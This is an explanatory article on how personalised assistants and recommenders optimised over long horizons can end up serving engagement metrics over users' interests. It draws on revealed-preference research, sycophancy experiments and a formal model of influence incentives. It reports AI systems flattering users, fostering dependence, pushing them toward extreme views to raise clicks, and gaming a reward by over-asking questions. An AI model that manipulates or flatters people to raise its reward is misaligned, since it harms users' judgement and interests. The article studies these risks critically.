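# Long-horizon optimisation of a user's behaviour, and whose goals it serves

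## What does it mean to optimise a person's behaviour over a long horizon?

A personalised assistant is a program that adapts to one person. It uses earlier conversations with that person to draft their emails, answer their questions, and suggest what to cook or buy. Its developer, the company that trains and revises it, can also tune it to increase some measure of the user's behaviour, such as how often they press a thumbs-up button, how many suggestions they accept, or whether they return the next week. This tuning becomes long-horizon optimisation when it takes into account what the user does over weeks or months, not only how they react to the latest reply.

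The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to observe. Developers can measure engagement by counting clicks, minutes and messages, and retention by counting who comes back after a day, a week or a month. They have no comparable measure of a person's interests, meaning what is good for the person or what they would endorse on reflection, and people sometimes make choices that serve those interests poorly.

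### Policies, rewards and horizons

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, begins with the example of a thermostat that switches a heater on or off and receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The point is the reward. The policy is the rule the thermostat uses to decide, from the room temperature, whether the heater should be on. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. Training then makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

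In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which takes the conversation as input and outputs a reply. Reward is harder to measure because no sensor can detect whether a reply is good. Developers therefore collect human judgements of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate replies they haven't seen. They then train the chatbot using those predictions as the reward.

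A policy usually acts more than once, so the quantity that training maximises is a sum:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_H$$

Each r is the reward at one step, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps that count. When H is 1, the optimisation is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward matters. When a task has no fixed end, engineers multiply each later reward by a constant factor below 1 for every step of delay. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb by which a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. The time this covers depends on what counts as a step, since a hundred messages can fit into an afternoon, while a hundred daily visits take more than three months.

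Ordinary chatbot training has a short horizon. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the model gets a prompt from a dataset, writes one reply and receives one reward, and the reply has no effect on which prompt comes next. The reply's later effects on the reader don't change the reward. Developers can model a whole conversation as a longer task, but this isn't the standard method.

### A writing assistant over 90 days

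Suppose someone who wants to become a better writer uses a writing assistant in a word processor. The developer scores the assistant on how much the user relies on it. Each day's reward is the share of the user's sentences that the assistant contributed to, and the total score is the sum of these rewards over 90 days.

Two policies can be compared using invented figures. The rewriting policy takes clumsy paragraphs and returns polished ones. The user relies on it for 60% of sentences every day, for a total of 54 over 90 days. The explaining policy points to the clumsy sentence, says what is wrong with it and helps the user repair it. The user likes this and relies on it for 70% of sentences in the first month, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, because by then the user gets most sentences right without help. Its total is 42.

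A developer who looks only at day one prefers the explaining policy, by 0.7 to 0.6, but one who adds up all 90 days prefers the rewriting policy, by 54 to 42. Neither calculation includes the user's skill.

### How behaviour becomes a training signal

Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show, were trained on people's behaviour long before chatbots were. A recommender logs what it showed each person and whether they then clicked, watched to the end, bought or scrolled past, so nobody has to fill in a form. From this log it learns to estimate how likely a person is to click on a given item, and it puts the most likely items at the top.

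The code editor Cursor applies much the same idea to an assistant. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, minus 0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. With those numbers, a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the policy also learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The reward used in production is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher.

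Users have fewer natural occasions to accept a model's output in conversation, so developers rely on ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearted replies among them to a tenth, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of preceding conversation. They then used that estimate as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI similarly combines several signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company weighs, and explains that one update to ChatGPT added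 thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward.

Memory can also personalise an assistant, by changing what the model reads before it replies rather than the model itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that goes through past chats and keeps an up-to-date summary of the user's projects, tastes and constraints. The summary can include preferences that the user never stated as preferences. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local options. The same policy can therefore treat two people very differently. Memories can also be used in training, because OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* allows the company to use them to improve its models unless the user opts out.

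Some researchers directly train a model to build the user profile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users*, built PersonalAgent, which works through a conversation one turn at a time and fills in a form with 11 broad categories and more than 180 finer ones, from hobbies to communication style. A second language model compares each new entry with the correct answer and scores it on whether it is complete, informative, consistent and free of made-up details. Training maximises a weighted sum of these scores over all the turns. Over ten turns of a test conversation, the measured fit between PersonalAgent's replies and the user's preferences rose from 23% to 84%.

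The data behind such profiles increasingly resembles a recommender's. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can infer the preferences of 56 fictional users from old chats mixed with logs of browsing, ordering, reviewing and searching. The tasks cover food delivery, shopping and travel, and the users' tastes change between tasks on a schedule that the researchers wrote.

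Simulated users are attractive because collecting data from real people is slow and raises privacy concerns. For *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) had language models play 32 characters going about their day at home. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant decided whether to suggest something, and the simulated user scored the decision out of four, with one point each for content, frequency, timing and manner. At the end of each simulated day, the assistant trained on pairs of better and worse suggestions. Over 14 days, the average score rose from about 2.2 to 3.3, and the assistant went from about 24 suggestions an hour to about six. Three graduate students checked a sample of the scores and found 91% of them reasonable. However, the scoring was based on characters that the researchers fixed in advance, so the experiment tests whether an assistant can learn a person's tastes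 but provides little evidence about whether it changes them.

Cursor does the opposite with Composer, its coding agent, and trains it on real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor does this because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Feedback on an edit arrives within about an hour, and the company can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours.

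### What "against" means

When engineers talk about optimising a model against a reward model or a test, they mean that training repeatedly adjusts the model and keeps the changes that raise its score. Optimising against a person works the same way, with the person's responses serving as the score. The policy shifts towards whatever gets more suggestions accepted, more hearts or more return visits. This requires no hostility or intent from either the company or the software.

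Composer is a small example. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Over training, it therefore became more likely to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. The developers wanted some clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing fell steeply until the developers noticed and changed the reward formula.

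The same pressure can also work in the user's favour, as it did when Tab learned to interrupt less. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a stricter check than any simulation, because people trying to get work done will not put up with a model that games its score. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument is sound to the extent that this condition holds. It is most convincing for code, where users soon notice a bad edit, and weaker for the writing assistant, whose user may take months to discover that they have learned nothing.

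### Measure, horizon and chooser

What the developer measures, how far ahead the optimisation extends, and who chose the measure can each vary independently, though they are easy to confuse.

A system's horizon is how far ahead it considers the effects of its actions, which is separate from how long it trains or how much it remembers. The *ProPerSim* assistant trains for 14 days, but Kim and colleagues note that it uses only immediate rewards, and they leave long-term satisfaction to future work. It never accepts a lower score now for a higher one later. Similarly, OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory for use over several years, but in any given conversation those years are in the past, so remembering them doesn't give ChatGPT a longer horizon.

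Optimising over many steps need not involve the user's approval. PersonalAgent adds up rewards over a whole conversation, but the reward is for accuracy, and the user's next message comes from an existing dialogue regardless of what the system has inferred. The system therefore could not raise its score by pleasing the user or changing their behaviour.

Developers can also take long-run behaviour into account by choosing a reward that is linked to it, even if they train the chatbot myopically, one reply at a time. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to stay may simply give more hearts. The team did not train on retention itself, and cautions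 that such distant signals are much harder to model.

Long-horizon optimisation can also come from choosing between finished models. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. If the writing assistant's developer ran a similar trial for 90 days and kept the version people relied on most, that choice would have a 90-day horizon even if every version had been trained on single replies.

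In all the commercial systems above, the developer chooses the goal, but someone else could. A user with a deadline might happily choose reliance and hand over as many sentences as possible. A teacher might choose the quality of what the user writes alone on day 90, and the explaining policy would then probably score higher over the same horizon.

### Three candidates for whose goals count

An assistant tuned over months could be serving the user as they are now, the user as they later become, or the developer. On day one, the user of a writing assistant wants to write better. By day 90, they may be a confident writer who needs little help, or they may have grown used to having the assistant write paragraphs for them and be content with that. The developer wants the user to rely on the assistant, perhaps because people who rely on a product keep paying for it.

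An assistant has no direct access to either version of the user. It works from its own picture of the person, which can be out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, treats the picture and the user's values as separate quantities. In its model, the assistant's picture moves a fraction of the way towards the user's current values at each step, while the assistant's influence draws the user back towards the picture.

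Developers often hold that their goals and their users' goals coincide. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users that "our goals are aligned with yours", and treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of commercial growth. The same visit can reflect both usefulness and growth. But a count of visits cannot show whether a user returns because the last session helped or because writing without the assistant has become difficult.

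## Why can people's choices be a poor guide to their interests?

Treating return visits as a sign that a product is useful relies on what economists call revealed preference. If someone could have had either of two things and took one, they presumably preferred it, so an observer can learn what people want by watching what they do. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, partly so that economists wouldn't have to guess what people were thinking. It suits software for much the same reason, because software can record what users click more easily than what they think.

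People's choices are often a good guide to their interests, and someone who orders the same lunch every day probably likes it. But choices can mislead when, for example, people act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that records of online behaviour contain a disproportionate share of such quick reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

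Habit causes a similar problem, since someone may open an app today mainly because they opened it yesterday. People can also lack the information they need to choose well, such as which medical treatment works, so the answer they prefer may not be the right one. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) considers a medical chatbot trained on the preferences of people keen on healthy living. The chatbot would probably recommend diet and exercise over statins, which lower cholesterol, even for a patient who would do better on statins.

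Other effects, such as changes in a writing assistant user's own skill, appear too late for early clicks to reflect them. Better information would help the patient and perhaps the writer, but it would do little for the party guest, who already knows about chips.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the chips example into a mathematical model of a person using a feed. They assume the platform wants to make its users happy, so the result doesn't depend on the platform being greedy. But the platform can observe only how long people stay.

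The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. The reflective self looks ahead, and its interests count as the person's. The impulsive self responds only to the current item, such as a post or a short video. The item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls the content's moreishness, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't appeal, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

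After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v to it on average but takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere, so the net gain is v − W. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, and each is a net loss of W.

A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains from them. After that, the reflective self wants to leave but has to wait for an item that fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the phases together gives

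$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Moreishness makes a visit longer and less valuable. If the visit's net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, so the visit's length and value are both zero.

The table works through an invented case in which v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net value to the reflective self |
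|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Moreish enough to drive the user away | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, but not moreish | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit by 40%, from 10 items to 14, and removes four-fifths of its value. A platform that tested this change and measured only session length would call it an improvement. It couldn't distinguish this change from finding content that stays interesting for longer, which would also lengthen visits to 14 items but would raise their net value from 5 to 7.

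Visits get longer as p rises to about 0.83, where they last 15 items and are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey", and the platform loses one of its heaviest users after a long run of good engagement figures.

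Tracking return visits helps somewhat, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to come at all. But the reflective self will come back for any net value above zero. A platform that maximised session length without losing any users would settle just below 0.83, where users keep returning but gain almost nothing.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose making items more moreish also makes them more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4 times p. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with 11 items per visit and a net value of 6. Up to that point, longer visits leave the user better off. A platform maximising session length would raise p further, to about 0.9, where visits last more than 18 items and the net value is back to zero.

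In the model, past visits don't change what users want, so there is no habit, and users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, so the model may understate the harm.

### How far ahead a user must plan

A user who understood all this could try to train the platform by ignoring whatever they didn't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead such a user has to plan for the effort to be worthwhile.

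The calculation uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then makes its best response. Here the user commits first to how often they will engage with each kind of item, and the algorithm responds with the recommendations that bring it the most engagement. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage, and their impulsive self determines for how long.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener stays longer when those songs play, so the platform benefits from playing them. Suppose most other listeners really do want the singer, so the platform plays the songs by default. The listener can show that they are different by refusing the songs, but each time they give up a song they would have partly enjoyed.

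Say that a calm track is worth 10 to the listener and a song by the singer is worth 8. Refusing the song costs 8 now. Once the platform has got the message, each later recommendation is worth 10 instead of 8, so the listener needs four of them to recover the loss. Including the refusal itself, the listener must care about more than five steps. The general formula for this critical horizon is

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

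where r_b is the value of the rewarding item and r_a is the value of the tempting one. If the song were worth 9, the critical horizon would be ten steps, and if it were worth 5, only two. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one, although the listener then also loses less by giving in.

A listener who plans less far ahead accepts the song every time, and the platform keeps playing the singer. The listener ends up serving the algorithm's objective, even though the listener moves first in the game.

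Shirali then adds a button that the listener can press to show disinterest. Pressing it brings no pleasure and takes a little effort, say 1 point. Without the button, the listener can only show disinterest by refusing the song. With it, they can show disinterest and still accept some of the songs. If the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm tracks do, the listener can accept almost half of them before the singer becomes the platform's better option. Steering now loses the listener about 5 points, 4 from refusing songs and 1 from pressing the button, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. A button that took less effort would shorten it further.

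Shirali didn't test these theoretical results on people. They assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has worked out the users' strategies. The first assumption is demanding for another of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the client while delaying real progress. A client who mistakes validation for progress wouldn't know what to refuse.

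### Measuring the gap

To measure how far people's behaviour departs from their interests, researchers need evidence besides the behaviour itself. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) looked for that evidence in what people do to restrain themselves. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

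To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used these apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so cutting back had made it easier to keep their use down.

To test self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day and blocked the app once the time ran out. The tool was optional, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's use of apps fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is hard to reconcile with revealed preference, because people whose scrolling reflects what they want have no reason to pay for a tool that limits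 it.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, a kind of mistake that the two-selves model rules out.

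The 31% estimate depends on the economic model, and the participants were volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting their limits. The experiment also came before short videos took over many feeds. Even if the estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the use would remain with perfect self-control. People can also use social media too much and still be better off for having it. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of the annual benefit to American users from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

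The experiment shows that people overuse their phones, but not whether ranking by engagement gives them things they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they had 806 users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. For comparison, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like each one.

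Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Users' behaviour therefore made the ranking look much more successful than their stated preferences did. However, the differences in stated preference are small, and the study covered only one point in time, with a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

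Personal advice is harder to judge than tweets. Twitter users could say which tweets they would rather not see, but people asking for advice often can't tell good advice from flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

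The participants preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In both the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, they also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Compared with those who got the critical replies, they were 25 to 62% more convinced that they had been right and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations. Participants there also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those written after sycophantic advice contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

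Users gave no sign of noticing the flattery, perhaps because it came in neutral language. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect.

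The ratings accurately reflected what people liked, but people gave them before the advice had any consequences. Developers collect the ratings they use to train chatbots at the same stage. The study has a similar limitation, since it measured intentions after one conversation and not whether anyone later apologised. It also compared approval with disapproval but didn't include a neutral reply. Being less willing to apologise is a loss only if an apology was due, and nobody had established who was at fault in the live conversations.

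### The charge of paternalism

Even if people's choices can mislead, a developer that overrules its users replaces their judgement with its own, which may be mistaken or self-interested. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve well-being, accepts that people may resist guidance if it is heavy-handed.

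Even if choices are an imperfect guide to people's interests, they often carry information that people struggle to put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When participants picked which agent should act for them, they chose the more accurate one about half the time. This gives limited support for using choices as evidence, because Ellis and Huang judged the agents by how well they predicted further choices, which assumes that those choices were good ones.

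Asking people what they want also has problems. Their answers tend to reflect ideals and what sounds respectable, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) points out, and can be too abstract to use. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated more than 29,000 responses. Features the survey never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven qualities. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings.

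Following stated wishes can also have unwelcome effects. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents.

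Some wishes don't show in people's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses people who fall for clickbait but wish they were not the sort of person who does. Their clicks look exactly like those of someone who enjoys it, so a recommender would have to ask users about this wish to take it into account.

Much of the objection no longer applies when users set the limits themselves. In the phone experiment, participants chose their own limits, and the researchers let some of them override these after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. Someone who needed the app could still get in, but not on impulse. Allcott and colleagues apply similar reasoning to product design. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, and engaging if users enjoy it enough to want more of it in future. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, but only the addictive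 kind works against users' interests. Choices made in advance can also be mistaken, since people's preferences may change and a strict limit can hold them to a decision they now regret.

Self-imposed limits wouldn't have helped the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because they saw nothing wrong with the advice and had no reason to restrict it. Someone else has to notice the problem, but they don't have to take the decision away from the user. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot could bring it up and still let the user decide whether to apologise.

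## Why would a longer horizon give a system reason to change its user?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, the user's wants are fixed, so the platform can raise its metrics only by choosing different content. Real people change over weeks of use. If a system's actions contribute to that change, a policy can also score higher by changing the user into someone who produces more reward.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has repeatedly made this argument about social media. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says that instead of showing people what already interests them, a system can get more clicks by sending them content that "turns them into somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking".

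Part of the gain comes from predictability. Suppose someone clicks on political posts on half of their visits and on gardening posts on the other half, depending on their mood. A recommender that can't detect the mood will pick the right kind of post about half the time, however accurate its model of the person's tastes. If months of heated political posts leave the person clicking on 90% of them, the click rate rises to 90%, even though the recommender is no better at detecting moods. Russell thinks people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a system rewarded for clicks would get more of them by making its users more extreme. Each nudge could be tiny, because a heavy user receives hundreds a day. Tomašev and colleagues describe a broader incentive to move users towards whatever preferences are easier for the system to satisfy.

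Russell bases his claim on mathematical models because social media companies keep the relevant data to themselves. The models show what would raise the score, but not whether any platform's algorithm has done it.

### A model in which the user can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the system takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The reward function stays the same, which amounts to assuming that the person whose preferences it represents never changes.

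Their replacement, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as the draft on the screen.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user. A cognitive state, θ, includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the user judges an action.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the user's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
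- R with a subscript θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state, which gives the scores that the user would assign while in that state.

The system's actions can now change the reward function as well as the world. Two versions of the same person may also score the same action differently, so "maximise the reward" is ambiguous until someone decides whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. The one closest to engagement is the real-time reward objective, in which the user at each step scores that step:

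$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t. Clicks fit this formula because each click depends on the user's state at the time. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks is therefore maximising something close to real-time reward. So is a writing assistant whose objective is the sum of the user's daily reliance on it.

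To say that a system changed someone, we need to know how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, a policy that does nothing at every step. A policy influences the user if the user's cognitive states develop differently under it than under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy influences the user, so there is no incentive in this sense if even one of them does not.

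The definition is deliberately broad. It covers side effects, so a reward for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people. It also covers welcome changes, such as those a good tutor makes to a pupil.

The baseline can be hard to specify. For a writing assistant, doing nothing could mean a blank page, a spellchecker or last year's version of the product, and the user might write differently after 90 days with each. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also measures how far a policy moves people's preferences from a baseline over a given horizon. It allows other reference policies as the baseline and says the right one depends on cultural and developmental context. Researchers who choose different baselines could therefore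 disagree about how much an assistant influenced its user, even if they agree on what it did.

### When influence starts to pay

In the main example in Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown more of them at +100 and the system doing nothing at −100.

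Bob scores the first act of influence as his ordinary self, because he hasn't changed yet, and all the later ones as a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, constant influence therefore scores a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Horizon in steps | Doing nothing | Influence at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

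The best policy is to influence Bob when the horizon is three steps or longer. At one or two steps, the best policy leaves him alone, even though the system has the same powers and Bob is just as easy to persuade. The second and third rows differ only in how much of the converted Bob's approval is included in the total.

Ordinary Bob's objection counts only once, which may seem unfair to him. He could make his score more negative in proportion to the horizon, so that the system never gained by influencing him. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this forever. Adding their scores also assumes that one version's points are worth the same as the other's, which philosophers and economists dispute.

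In another of the paper's examples, influencing the user earns a higher total score even though both the original and the changed user would rather be left alone. The original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed user scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the user alone earns 15. Influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. For a chatbot trained on hearts, the equivalent would be making people give hearts more freely in general, whatever they thought of the particular replies.

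High scores from a changed user don't show that the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while a fitness assistant decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them after exercising. The model is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.

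The same arithmetic applies to the writing assistant. Suppose it can make its user dependent by taking over passages that the user wanted to write. For the first 10 days this irritates the user, and the assistant scores 2 units a day less than if it had left the user's habits alone. From day 11 the user needs more help, and the assistant scores 1 unit a day more. For any horizon H longer than 10 days, the net gain from dependence is

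$$-2 \times 10 + 1 \times (H - 10) = H - 30$$

Dependence increases the system's total reward only when the horizon exceeds 30 days. In general, if influence lowers reward by c a day for d days and then raises it by g a day, it increases the total when the horizon exceeds d(1 + c/g). If the developer discounted later rewards by a constant daily factor instead of setting a fixed end, dependence would increase the discounted total once the factor exceeded about 0.96, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 25 days.

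### Why the size of the initial cost doesn't prevent it

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues shows that these results aren't artefacts of the chosen numbers, at least within a restricted class of models. In this class, the user has exactly two reward functions, an original one and a changed one. There are finitely many states and actions, and no action's outcome depends on chance. The user changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state that it can reach, and the change is irreversible.

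Suppose that, in the long run, the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step from the changed user than it could ever earn while leaving the user unchanged. Then, by the theorem, every best-scoring policy changes the user once the horizon is long enough.

A longer horizon gives the system more time to recover the reward it loses by changing the user. The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and then does whatever gives the higher average reward. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. Afterwards, the policy gains some margin over the alternatives at each step, however small, and over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the loss. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many alternatives, so some horizon is long enough for the policy to beat them all.

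A larger initial penalty therefore only lengthens the horizon at which influencing the user outscores not influencing them. If ordinary Bob scored the first act of influence at −100,000 instead of −100, influence would still do so at horizons of 1,113 steps or more.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he changes back if the system does nothing. The system still gains by influencing him, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for the incentive but not necessary. Reversibility can still matter a great deal. The system loses nothing by keeping Bob converted, since he enjoys the content that does it. If a change faded quickly and the system had to keep irritating the user to maintain it, the loss from irritating the user could exceed the gain from the change at every horizon.

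The theorem also describes only the best-scoring policies, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. Its "some horizon" could be ten days or ten thousand years.

### Longer horizons also expose delayed costs

Carroll and colleagues argue that lengthening the horizon has three effects, one of which discourages influence. Keeping horizons as short as possible may therefore not be the best choice for developers, even though the theorem might suggest it.

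A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to teach someone a difficult idea or form a habit, a system trained with a 10-step horizon can't do either during training. More kinds of influence also become worthwhile, because later gains have more time to outweigh an initial loss. The system could convert Bob in a single step, but doing so brought a net gain only from the third step. A longer horizon can also discourage influence, because delayed losses begin to count.

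A clickbait headline wins a click today, but the reader feels cheated and trusts the recommender less tomorrow. If the recommender optimises over a single step, only the click counts, so clickbait is the best policy. Over a longer horizon, the clicks later lost from disillusioned readers also count, and honest headlines can be the better policy. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and its tests supported the idea. They warn, however, that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover ways to form addictive habits in its users, which it could not do with a horizon of one step.

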